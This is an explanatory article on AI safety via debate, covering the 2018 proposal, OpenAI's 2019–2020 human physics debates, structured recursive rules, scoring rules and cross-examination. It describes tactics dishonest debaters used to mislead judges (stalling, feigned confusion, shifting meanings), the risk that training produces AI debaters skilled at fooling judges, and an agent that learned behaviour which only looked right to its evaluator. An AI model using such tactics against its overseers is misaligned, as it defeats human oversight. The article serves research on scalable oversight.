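# Human Debate Experiments with Non-Expert Judges: Cross-Examination and Long Computations

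## Why test debate with people before testing it with AI systems?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their overseers. Two experts argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who lacks their expertise decides which answer is better. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), intending the debaters to be AI systems. In several later experiments, people filled all the roles. OpenAI ran a series of debates about physics in 2019 and 2020, and starting in 2022, university researchers measured whether such debates help judges answer correctly.

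The problem debate is meant to address can also arise between people. Suppose a layperson hires a physicist to answer physics questions and pays according to how good the answers look. In *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI's work in the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues point out that this arrangement rewards lazy and incorrect answers. A plausible wrong answer earns as much as a right one and may take less work. Developers train AI systems in a similar way when human raters score a system's outputs and training pushes the system towards whatever scores well. This works while the raters can tell good work from bad, but a system with superhuman knowledge of physics would put them in the layperson's position. Barnes and colleagues mention a small case that had already occurred, in which an agent in a three-dimensional simulator learned the wrong behaviour because it looked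 right in the two-dimensional clip the evaluator watched.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner, following an instruction such as "favour whoever said the most useful true thing". One agent's win is the other's loss. Developers would train the agents by having copies of one system play each other, as they had done for the board game Go. After training, users can get answers without holding a debate.

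Their example is the question of where to go on vacation. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which the judge prefers because it is warmer. The first agent objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge had not thought of the passport but can easily follow the exchange, and if the first agent has nothing more to add, Bali wins. The debate never covers beaches, prices or flight times. These omissions do no harm if both agents are strong debaters, because an agent with a better argument would have used it. One well-played debate is therefore evidence about all the debates they might have had, much as an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger from the score of a game, without understanding the moves.

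Debate depends on the central claim of "AI Safety via Debate" (Irving et al., 2018), that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the claim is true, an agent that lies will tend to lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, so training agents to win will also train them to be honest. If it is false, the same training produces agents that are good at fooling the judge. "AI Safety via Debate" offers some evidence for the claim but no general proof, and treats its truth in any particular setting as an empirical question.

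### What ideal debaters could settle

What they do prove belongs to complexity theory, the part of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Such a judge is "fast" in the sense used here. Working alone it can answer only fairly easy questions. If one expert can hand it a solution to check, it can deal with harder ones, and if a second expert can reply, harder ones still. The first debater wins on a question *q* when

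∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

that is, when there is an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a further statement, and so on to the end of the debate, that leaves the judge saying yes. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this form cover the whole of PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For every problem in PSPACE, then, there is a fast judge with whom perfect play leads to the right answer.

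Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a dispute about a long computation. Alice states how many primes there are up to 2ⁿ and how many are in the lower half of the range, which also gives her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob picks the part with the error, and they continue until a single number is left. The judge only adds and subtracts until then, and finally checks whether that number is prime. For n = 100, the range holds about 10³⁰ numbers, but 100 halvings are enough to reach a single one.

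But Bob must always know which half contains the error. In the theorem he can, because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

Two other classes, NEXP and MA, matter for the later work. NEXP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer always has a proof, but one that may be exponentially long and so too long for a fast judge to read. In MA, a "yes" answer has a short proof, which a fast checker with access to random numbers can verify with only a small chance of error. Every problem in MA is also in PSPACE, and every problem in PSPACE is also in NEXP. Barnes and colleagues found that cross-examination, a rule they added in 2019, raises the theoretical reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. This result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which Barnes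 and colleagues call clearly unrealistic. A year later, Barnes and Christiano concluded in *Debate update* that if the debaters can compute only for polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA.

### People in place of AI debaters

The theorem also idealises the judge. *H* always applies its rule, whereas people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues worried that an honest debater might need a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. The only experiment with measured results in their paper could not test this because it involved no people. Two search programs debated the identity of a handwritten digit by revealing six of its pixels to an image classifier, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9%. The classifier had weaknesses that a liar could exploit (most successful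 lies involved an 8 or a 9), but we can learn little from them about a person's weaknesses.

Irving and Askell (2019) suggested in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that debate might correct a judge's biases and extend their reasoning if the judge's ability is above some threshold, but make the biases worse if it is below. They did not know which side of the threshold people fall on, or whether there is a sharp threshold. AI systems of the time were far from able to argue in ordinary language, so they proposed that people play the debaters. They compared this to the "Wizard of Oz" technique in research on human-computer interaction, where a hidden person plays the part of the machine, except that here nobody hides the substitution. In their announcement of the paper, they wrote that OpenAI was starting such research and hiring social scientists for it.

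People can stand in for AI systems because the judge faces much the same problem in either case. Both debaters know more than the judge, both want to win, and the judge can check little of what they say. If a set of rules makes honesty the best strategy for human experts, it is at least a candidate for training AI systems. In the proposal, AI debaters would be free to choose their answers and could even agree. People may tell the truth out of habit, so experimenters instead assign the correct answer to one debater, the honest debater, and a worse answer to the other, the dishonest debater. If the honest debater could beat every possible dishonest debater, honesty would be the best strategy.

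A useful experiment of this kind is hard to set up. Irving and Askell listed nine criteria for the task, the last two of them optional or ideal. The experimenters must know the right answer, and the wrong one must look plausible to the judge. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge must be able to check some facts. A debate about a coin toss that the judge never sees, for example, would be useless. A full proof must be too long to fit in the debate, or one side could write it out. The judge should not be able to detect a lie from a debater's manner, and there should be enough questions and participants for statistical analysis. Ideally, the task would also involve known human biases and resemble the problems for which people will want AI advice. Several of these criteria conflict, most obviously those that keep the question from being too easy and those that keep it from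 being too hard.

Informal debates at OpenAI about theoretical computer science gave an early idea of the practical problems. In one, the lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In the next debate, the team let the judge ask questions throughout. The subject was how fast a quantum computer can solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of a logical circuit's inputs makes its output true. The liar claimed to have a method that takes roughly N² steps for N inputs. Each side could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. The honest debater used theirs to establish that the probabilities of all outcomes in quantum physics must add up to one, then argued that a step in the liar's method broke this rule. All the judges, including several who only read the transcript, picked the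 honest side. Irving and Askell warn against treating the transcript as data, and one debate would prove very little anyway.

Even a long run of honest wins would leave doubts about the method. Scientists often explain what they believe but rarely have to defend a false theory consistently, so the honest side may win because its opponents are bad at lying. Training the debaters and keeping the successful ones reduces this problem, but there may always be a better dishonest strategy that nobody has found. People also have "tells". For example, a judge could give both sides fifteen seconds to name as many details of a hidden picture as they can, which is easy for the honest debater and hard for a human liar, though perhaps not for an AI system. For such reasons, Irving and Askell worried mainly about experiments that make an unsound method look sound, and thought that a negative result might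 be easier to believe than a positive one. That seems reasonable, since a trick that works for a human liar will probably be available to a more capable one, but a more capable honest debater might also find a reply that the human expert missed. Irving and Askell put more hope in comparisons. A finding that one set of rules works better than another may still hold for AI debaters even if the measured accuracy does not.

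### Two kinds of expertise gap

How much an experiment can show also depends on whether the judge lacks access to a source or an understanding of the subject. A lack of access is easier to arrange. Irving and colleagues described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", and they built a website for a simple version. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each debater may reveal a single pixel. For example, the honest debater marks the centre of a small rectangle as the cat's green eye. The liar, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. The honest debater answers that if it were grass, there should be green above or below it, and the dispute narrows until one pixel can decide it.

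Later studies used written texts instead of pictures. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer, and the judges had not read the whole text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) let judges take part in longer debates and compared these with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert. It used fictional stories so that judges could rarely guess the answer from what they already knew.

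A judge can also lack understanding rather than information. One of OpenAI's physics questions is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The judge can see everything the debaters can, but may still get the answer wrong after reading the whole debate. A verified quotation can sometimes settle a dispute about a story, but here the judge has to understand a concept such as displacement well enough to see which side is misusing it. Barnes and colleagues also tried questions about texts, and chose physics partly because they thought any workable method must handle unfamiliar concepts. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that access to a text is a limited notion of an expertise gap and that their findings may not extend to differences in knowledge or reasoning skill.

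More recent studies have kept human judges but used AI debaters. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) recorded what its judges already believed about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) relied on the difference between a capable AI system and judges without specialist knowledge, and gave the debaters no hidden text. The table lists these studies with the earlier ones.

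| Year | Team | Debaters | Judges | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Irving and colleagues | People who could see a photograph | People who could not see it | Cat or dog |
| 2019 | Irving and Askell | Experts at OpenAI | Laypeople, either present or reading the transcript | Theoretical computer science |
| 2019 | Barnes and colleagues | Researchers and contractors | Online crowdworkers at first, then more carefully chosen judges | Mainly physics puzzles |
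| 2020 | Barnes and Christiano | People working with the research team | People | Physics puzzles |
| 2022 (April) | Parrish and colleagues | People who knew the text, one argument per answer | People who had not read the full text | Reading comprehension |
| 2022 (October) | Parrish and colleagues | Authors of arguments and counter-arguments | People with or without the arguments | Reading comprehension |
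| 2023 | Michael and colleagues | 19 people, 12 of them student debaters; also GPT-4 | The same 19 people, on stories they had not read | Reading comprehension, science fiction |
| 2025 | Rahman and colleagues | AI systems | People with recorded beliefs about COVID-19 | Controversial claims |
| 2026 | Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 507 online participants across all conditions | Ten little-known developments in science and technology |

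## What went wrong when experts argued freely, and how were the rules tightened?

OpenAI's 2019 debates began with almost no rules. Two debaters took turns writing free text of up to 350 characters, much like the short statements in the game that Irving and colleagues had proposed. The honest debater had to stay truthful, while the dishonest debater could mislead the judge. After trying several other subjects, the team settled on *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles by L. C. Epstein that range from mechanics to relativity. The puzzles require little calculation but a careful understanding of the concepts.

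The team was looking for faults in the rules and did not run the debates as a controlled experiment. In a 2021 episode of the podcast AXRP, Barnes said that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what they had done. The team let people try to win, then changed the rules to favour honesty more. Once a set of rules seemed reliable, Barnes and colleagues planned to test it with harder questions, more debates and perhaps a bounty for breaking it, but in 2019 failures were still easy to find. They therefore describe in some detail how debates failed but do not report how often this happened.

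### The floating ice puzzle

Many of the team's examples use the puzzle about the floating ice cube with an air bubble in it. The answer is that the water level stays the same when the ice melts.

A floating object displaces its own weight of water, as Walorski explains in *If you had an iceberg in a bathtub and it melted*, so one kilogram of ice without an air bubble displaces one litre. Water expands when it freezes, so the ice has a volume of about 1.09 litres, and the extra 0.09 litres stick out above the surface. When the ice melts, it becomes one litre of water and exactly fills the space it took up below the surface. If the same ice contains half a litre of air, its volume grows to about 1.59 litres but it weighs almost the same, so it still displaces one litre and floats higher. It also melts into one litre of water, which again fills the space the ice took up below the surface.

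Epstein's version has three baths, all full to the brim, with an iceberg in each. One iceberg contains an air bubble, one a pocket of unfrozen water and one an iron railway spike. In *icebergs in baths what happens to water level*, a forum user, neorich, reports the book's reasoning about the first. Moving the bubble to the top of the iceberg doesn't change the weight, so the displacement stays the same. Popping the bubble doesn't change it either, and leaves an ordinary iceberg. The second bath also stays full when the ice melts. In the third, the level falls, because the spike displaced its own weight of water while the ice held it up, but displaces only its own volume, which is much less, once it lies on the bottom.

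The same forum user objected to this answer because air has weight too. The trapped air must displace a little water while the ice floats, so the level should drop when the air escapes. This is a fair point in principle, but a litre of air weighs little more than a gram, so the drop would be at most about a thousandth of the bubble's volume. The book ignores this effect, but a debater who had to defend the answer "it falls" could spend a whole debate on it.

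### How free debates went wrong

For debate to work, the honest debater must be able to focus the debate on the flaw in the dishonest argument and have it decided there. The dishonest debater would then have to avoid any claim that looks false on close inspection, which should make it much harder to argue for a wrong answer. Barnes and colleagues found that this often didn't happen in the free-text debates. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or called them too vague to answer, and the judge had trouble tracking which objections had received a reply. The two sides tended to repeat slightly different versions of their most persuasive point instead of narrowing down their disagreement.

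One exchange about the ice shows how this worked. After getting the opponent to agree to a point, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same after melting if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place. The question was probably well chosen, since an air bubble is an extreme case of uneven density. Answering yes would have nearly conceded the debate, while answering no would have required explaining why the arrangement of the ice matters when its weight does not change. Instead of answering, the dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density stayed constant, then asked why the honest debater gave the same answer for two cases with different densities. According to Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater was pretending not to understand in order to stall and take control of the conversation.

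A judge could hardly have penalised this reply, since it contains no false statement and a puzzled honest person might have written the same thing. Penalising every request for clarification would also have hurt honest debaters. The team tried more capable and motivated judges and let them question the debaters, but the debates remained unreliable.

Dishonest debaters could also win without evading anything, by choosing how to approach the problem. They would break the question down in the wrong way and then make true claims that led to the wrong answer. With the ice, for example, a debater might say that the bubble takes up room below the waterline, that the air escapes when the ice melts, and that the water can then move into the space. All of this can be true, and it strongly suggests that the level falls. But it leaves out that the bubble makes the ice sit higher in the water, so the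 amount of water the ice displaces depends only on its weight. The honest debater has to replace the whole approach, rather than deny any one statement, in 350 characters while the opponent keeps talking about the space.

Barnes and colleagues noticed that honest debaters seemed to do worse when they only attacked the other side's case than when they presented their own. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, raised a similar worry about the imbalance between attack and defence, which is well known in competitive policy debate. Speaking first or last might also be an advantage. The team therefore wanted a format in which both debaters move at the same time, present their own case, and can attack the other's.

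### The structured rules

Barnes told Filan that people often dismiss the idea of debate because political debates are so dismal. She had once thought the same, but came to believe that hardly anyone had tried to design a debate format that favours the truth. The rules the team had reached by the end of 2019 are an attempt to do this. At the start of each round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The round then goes as follows.

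1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, made up of two to four supporting claims. The argument can be at most 250 characters long, including the claim or objection it supports.
2. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time. They can raise as many as fit into 250 characters. An objection can be to a single claim or to the structure of the argument, for instance that the claims do not support the conclusion even if they are true.
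3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument. Challenging one means being prepared to let the whole debate depend on it.
4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, together with the claim it attacks. This is the step called recursion.
5. A depth limit, which goes down by one with each new round, keeps the debate finite. When the limit reaches zero, or no challenged objection is left, the judge decides whether the claim in the last round is more accurate and helpful with the objection added or without it. Whoever wins this round wins the debate.

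The judge can read the earlier rounds, but mainly to learn what the statements in the last round mean. To save space, debaters can number a piece of text and refer to it later by that number, and the judge can trust that these references are correct.

Under these rules a dishonest debater can no longer escape a difficult point by changing the subject. The debater has to concede or challenge each objection, and a challenged objection may become the only subject of the next round. The honest debater always presents a positive case and can attack a misleading framework by objecting to the structure. Barnes and colleagues had not decided who should choose among the challenged objections, so they let the dishonest debater choose. They meant this as the cautious option, because if honest debaters can win when their opponent picks the objection, they should also win under a fairer procedure.

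But recursion created a new problem. A 250-character statement can rarely define an unfamiliar concept precisely, and dishonest debaters used the ambiguity to change their meaning between rounds. The team introduced cross-examination in response.

The researchers were less sure what a judge should conclude when a debate ends early because nobody wants to challenge anything. They told judges to assume that each conceded objection would more likely than not have persuaded them if the debaters had argued it out, and that nobody had missed an obvious further objection. They also said they were pretty sure this was wrong. Suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning as things stand, and the dishonest debater raises an objection that would succeed only 20% of the time. The dishonest debater has reason to raise it, since their chance of winning is otherwise 10%. If the honest debater still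 has a 90% chance after conceding, they have reason to concede, because a challenge that becomes the next round would lower that chance to 80%. The judge then assumes the objection is probably sound, although the honest debater would have defeated it 80% of the time.

The following summer, *How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020) took up this kind of question, and Christiano answered with a rule that depends on how much of the debate remains. If no time is left, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said. If time is left and nobody challenges anything, the judge should assume that both debaters could have defended every statement they made. An opponent's silence is then evidence for a statement, because the opponent had a chance to attack it. The rule still relies on an opponent who can recognise a bad statement and has a reason to attack it.

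### Counting the primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues show how the rules fit together by working through a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The dishonest debater claims there are nine, and the honest debater correctly objects that there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19).

To reach nine, the dishonest debater has to count one prime too many somewhere. They claim that there are five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The count of four is correct, but the honest debater objects that there are only four primes up to 10, not five. The dishonest debater challenges this objection, and it becomes the subject of the next round. There, the dishonest debater splits the five into two primes "between 5 and 10" and three up to 5, and the count of three is correct.

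Whether the new claim is false depends on what "between" means. If the range from 5 to 10 includes 5, it does contain two primes, 5 and 7, but the dishonest debater has counted 5 twice and the parts no longer add up. If it excludes 5, the parts add up, but 7 is the only prime. The honest debater needs to know which is meant to decide whether to object to the claim or to the structure, so they ask in cross-examination. The dishonest debater replies that they mean numbers greater than 5 and up to 10. The last round is therefore about whether 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 include two primes or one, which the judge can check without counting the rest.

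Anyone can count the primes up to 20, so the example is not evidence that the rules work on hard questions. The honest debater, like Bob in the larger count of primes, knew in every round which part of the opponent's argument was wrong. With physics puzzles, an honest debater may be sure of the answer but unable to say exactly where a clever argument against it fails.

### Why the judge assumes that someone is honest

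Barnes and colleagues also told judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never misleads, which seems circular. Under this assumption, a judge who catches one debater lying can decide for the other, and anything both debaters agree on must be true. The judge can therefore look for signs of a lie instead of weighing two long arguments about an unfamiliar subject, which is much harder.

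The assumption that one debater is honest held in the human debates because the team had assigned that role. It would not be guaranteed for two AI systems in training, since both might be lying. Barnes and colleagues reply that the method can work without it, as long as honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time. The judge's choice between two liars would then not matter, because either liar would do better by switching to honesty.

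The researchers themselves point out that the best way to play may be hard to learn. Training improves a system in small steps by rewarding slightly better behaviour. If judges reliably prefer complete honesty but cannot tell a mostly honest debater from a thoroughly dishonest one, a system that starts out dishonest gets no reward for improving a little, and would have to reach complete honesty more or less by luck. A commenter on the writeup thought small improvements might be rewarded after all, because when both debaters lie and the debate ends as soon as one is caught, the more blatant liar will usually be caught first. The commenter admitted that this depends on how judges treat small errors, since a debater who can't defend a point will argue that it doesn't matter. Debates between an honest person and an assigned liar cannot settle the dispute, because neither debater is partly honest.

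### The repairs of 2020

The rules kept growing in 2020. In August, *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* described them as "somewhat complicated" and invited people to try to break them. It also offered $30 an hour to people who would train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more. Barnes and Christiano later listed the problems that had led to the new rules.

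Misleading frameworks remained a problem. Once a debate had to focus on a single claim, a dishonest debater could make only true claims and let the judge draw the wrong conclusion from them. The honest debater then had no false claim to pick for the next round. The new rules therefore added to every argument the question of which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round. If the honest debater chose this question, the next round would be about whether the claims supported the conclusion. In the ice example, the honest debater could agree that the bubble takes up room below the waterline and use the round to explain why this does not lower the water level.

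Under the new rules, judges also no longer have to decide whether a claim is true, which can be hard to settle. Barnes and Christiano use an old example from the philosophy of language, the claim that the King of France is bald when France has no king. A debate could get stuck on whether such a claim is true or false without anyone learning about the subject. Debaters now put forward smaller questions with their answers, and the opponent can suggest a different answer to any of them. The judge only has to say which of two answers is better, which is often possible even when neither is strictly true.

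The physics puzzles could also be unclear, as the dispute about the weight of the trapped air shows. The team therefore introduced a "question-definer", someone who knows no more physics than the judge and decides what the original question means. Debaters can ask this person whether to ignore friction, for instance. The question-definer can look at other puzzles from the same set to see what simplifications are usual, but sees neither the debate nor the answer.

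If a random draw decides which debater chooses the next subject in a recursive debate, a dishonest debater can return to the same question every time they win the draw, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can understand. To discourage this, Barnes and Christiano made debaters give up a small part of their score for the right to choose. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do so. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater chooses, and if both are, the draw decides. A debater now loses points each time they choose to repeat a question, while an honest debater who can expose a mistake should find the loss worthwhile.

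Uncertainty was harder to deal with. Honest experts are often unsure of a claim, and the rules should let them say so. But suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Debaters who learn to win as often as possible will therefore learn to overstate their confidence.

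Barnes and Christiano's solution was a proper scoring rule, which awards points so that people get the highest score on average by stating the probability they really believe. One such rule, the logarithmic score, gives a debater the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The best possible score is zero, and all others are negative. The table works out the example.

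| | Chance | Score for saying 98% | Score for saying 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 98% | −0.0202 | −0.0001 |
| The claim is false | 2% | −3.91 | −9.21 |
| Average score | | −0.098 | −0.184 |

Exaggerating gains a debater about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. The claim is false only once in fifty times, but the loss is large enough to outweigh the gains. On average, the two debaters' scores differ by about 0.086 points. This is the Kullback–Leibler distance between their estimates, the measure Barnes and Christiano proposed, and it can be read as the amount of evidence in favour of one debater over the other. The rule only helps if debaters care about their average score. Developers can train an AI system to do so, but people who just want to win the current debate would still have a reason to exaggerate.

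Even accurate probabilities can mislead when two claims are connected. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that A is true, that B is true, and that together they rule out the honest answer. The honest debater knows from a separate argument that A and B cannot both be true, but does not know which is false. Giving each a 50% chance is reasonable, but a judge who treats them as independent will conclude that both have a 25% chance of being true together, when the real chance is zero. Barnes and Christiano therefore made the answers conditional. When debaters answer a question in a series, they assume that the series' author answered the earlier ones correctly. The honest debater can then say that A has a 50% chance of being true and that B has no chance if A is true. This shows the judge that the argument fails somewhere, even though the honest debater cannot say whether A or B is false.

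## What is cross-examination, and how does it stop a debater from shifting meanings?

Recursion held dishonest debaters to one claim at a time, but it also separated that claim from the surrounding text that showed what it meant. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters quickly exploited this. In what is called the ambiguity problem, a debater used a phrase with several reasonable meanings, waited to see which part of their argument was attacked, and then claimed to have meant whatever suited that part.

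Judges were in a poor position to notice a debater changing the meaning of a phrase. According to *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, the judges in the summer of 2020 had five minutes and ruled only on the final round. If a phrase meant one thing in the first round and another in the third, a judge reading mainly the third would see nothing wrong.

### One phrase with two meanings

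In the simplest case, a dishonest debater wants to establish a false conclusion Y and does so through an ambiguous claim X. There are two reasonable ways to read X:

- X₁ is true, but Y does not follow from it.
- X₂ is false, but Y would follow from it.

The dishonest debater's argument has two steps, that X is true and that X implies Y. If the honest debater challenges the first step, the dishonest debater says X meant X₁, which is true. If the honest debater challenges the second, the dishonest debater says X meant X₂, which implies Y. No single meaning supports both steps, but once the debate recurses on one of them, the dishonest debater only has to defend that one. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and later carries on as if they had defended the bold one.

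Barnes and colleagues encountered this problem in the debates about a floating iceberg containing an air bubble. A dishonest debater argued that once the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. "The iceberg" can mean the whole object, including the air, or only the ice. If the whole bubble is under water, the kilogram of ice with half a litre of air displaces one litre, half of it ice and half air. After the air escapes and water fills the hollow, a full litre of ice is under water. The ice now displaces twice as much as before, but the total displacement is still one litre.

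A debater who has to defend the claim that the displacement increases can therefore talk about the ice alone, and be right. If the dispute is about whether the water spills over, the same debater can talk about the whole object, since a larger total displacement would make a full bath overflow. "Weight" is ambiguous too, since it can mean mass times gravity or the force with which the iceberg presses down. These differ slightly because the surrounding air buoys the iceberg up. "Displacement" might also include the air the iceberg displaces. Barnes and colleagues note that any of these differences could decide whether a statement about the iceberg's displacement is correct.

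The honest debater can try to explain the switch to the judge. They could write that their opponent needed the total displacement to increase in an earlier round but is now defending an increase only for the ice. Barnes and colleagues give an example of such an explanation that is about 220 characters long, and all of a debater's objections in a round have to fit into 250. The judge also has to go back to the earlier round and compare the two uses of the phrase. Such explanations sometimes worked, but not reliably, and the team expected them to work less well for concepts harder than volume and displacement.

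If a phrase had only two possible meanings, the honest debater could ask which one the opponent intended. This stops working when the phrase needs more explanation than the judge has time to read, because at least two meanings always remain. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a long computation whose memory is too large for the judge to read. The dishonest debater describes the memory at the start, middle and end in a few vague words. Many exact states may fit the description of the middle. Some of these could follow from the start and others could lead to the end, but none does both. The honest debater knows that the computation contains an error but cannot tell which half to challenge.

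The judge also can't just rule against anyone who is ambiguous. The honest debater has the same 250-character limit and has to explain the same unfamiliar concepts, so they will write ambiguous things too.

### Questioning an earlier version of the opponent

Barnes first looked for a way to make debaters commit to their claims in advance. She told the podcast host Filan (2021) that she had considered having them list every claim they would need and then refer only to claims on that list. She gave up on this because the list would have to cover every turn the debate might take, including questions an opponent chose because the list didn't answer them. She discussed the problem with Christiano, who she thinks mentioned it to Chelsea Voss. Voss had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, and suggested asking the question of a version of the debater who doesn't know what the debater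 learned later.

This became the rule that the team calls cross-examination. In the version of late 2019, it works as follows.

1. Instead of making an argument, a debater can choose an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer and write a question about it of at most 200 characters.
2. The question goes to a copy of the person who wrote that text, as they were immediately after writing it. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
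3. The questioner can ask the same question a moderate number of times, for example ten, and choose which answer to use.
4. All this happens outside the main debate, so it takes up none of the judge's time. If the questioner wants to use an answer, the question and answer appear in the transcript in place of an argument, with a note of who was under questioning.

Barnes explained to Filan that this effectively defines a statement's meaning as whatever its author would have said it meant if asked right after writing it, before knowing what would happen next.

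The dishonest debater's trick depends on knowing which step of the argument is under attack, and the copy doesn't know this. If the copy gives the same meaning every time, the honest debater can challenge the step that is false under that meaning. If it gives different meanings, the honest debater can quote the contradiction to the judge. A copy that picked one of two meanings at random would give the same answer to all ten of ten questions only about once in 500 tries. A copy that gave one meaning 90% of the time would avoid contradicting itself over ten questions about 35% of the time, but the honest debater could then prepare for the more common answer.

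If the honest debater used an ordinary question in the third round to ask what an earlier phrase meant, the dishonest debater could choose whichever meaning was most convenient by then. Asking in the first round would prevent this, but the judge would have to read a clarification of every phrase that might later matter. With copies, the honest debater can wait until a phrase matters, ask about it as if no time had passed, and show the judge only what is needed.

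Cross-examination also gave Barnes and colleagues something they had wanted earlier, a way for debaters to question each other about many claims before the main argument starts. This produces a stock of claims that both debaters accept and the judge can treat as true. Debaters can also force each other to take a position. Suppose a debater, asked whether claim C is true, replies that it is badly framed and neither true nor false. If the debater later relies on C, the opponent can quote this reply.

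One reader of the writeup asked whether an honest debater could have the same problem. For example, *x* might stand for 4 in one place and 2 in another because the debater squared it in only one of them. The reader thought this probably wouldn't cause problems, because the context would make clear what *x* meant. This seems right as long as the copy remembers the context well. The rule ensures that it does, because the copy has only just written the statement.

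### Three possible answers about the iceberg

The honest debater in the iceberg case can ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the volume of ice and air below the waterline or to the ice alone. The question does not reveal which step the honest debater wants to attack. Barnes and colleagues examine the three kinds of reply.

Suppose the copy usually says that "displacement" refers to the ice alone. Then the claim that the displacement increases is true, so the honest debater should instead challenge the inference from that claim to the overflow. Water spills over only if the total displacement increases, and having more ice under water does not show this, because air that used to take up room below the waterline is gone. If the dishonest debater then tries to switch to the total displacement, the honest debater can quote the copy's earlier answer.

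If the copy usually says that "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, the step to the overflow is valid, and the honest debater should attack the premise that the iceberg sinks lower in the water when the bubble opens. That premise is false under this meaning because part of the iceberg, the air, escapes. The honest debater can again quote the copy's answer if the dishonest debater later claims to have meant only the ice.

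The copy might also refuse to answer or say that neither description is right. This could be a fair complaint, because a debater who meant the weight of the displaced water, for instance, would not recognise their meaning in a question about volumes. Barnes and colleagues hope that the honest debater can rephrase the question to address it. If the copy objects to every version, the honest debater can quote one of its replies to show the judge that the opponent is being evasive. This is less decisive than the other two cases, because the judge has no false statement to look at and must decide whether a refusal is reasonable. The judge faced the same difficulty when the debater pretended not to understand a question about density. But a debater who will not say what they mean by "displacement" cannot easily use the word to argue that the bath overflows.

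### How this differs from other kinds of questioning

In cross-examination, one debater questions the other without the judge watching, and the answers come from a version of the opponent who knows nothing about the dispute that prompted the questions. This is more like police questioning two suspects in separate rooms, so that neither can fit their story to the other's, than like cross-examination in court. A court witness answers in front of the judge or jury, has usually had time to prepare, and may see where the questions are leading and adjust the answers.

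Cross-examination is easier to carry out with a language model than with a person. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines a debate with cross-examination as one in which both debaters and the judge can question independent copies of either debater, and the copies cannot communicate. Researchers can do this by running several copies of a language model, or by removing the debate's earlier messages from the model's input before questioning it. Under OpenAI's 2019 rule, only the debaters ask questions. The term has since gained another technical meaning. In the protocol studied in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), one debater goes through a computation and states the probability of each next bit. The other, the "cross-examiner", either accepts the probability or stops the debate to dispute it, and nobody asks what a statement meant.

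In the "interactive debate" of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the judge can ask either debater for clarification or draw attention to part of the problem. The question stays in the transcript, where both debaters can see it for the rest of the debate. This helps a confused judge, but the debater who answers has seen everything so far and can choose a meaning that fits it. The judge must also know enough to notice the doubtful phrase, whereas in cross-examination the expert opponent does this.

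### How people can imitate copies

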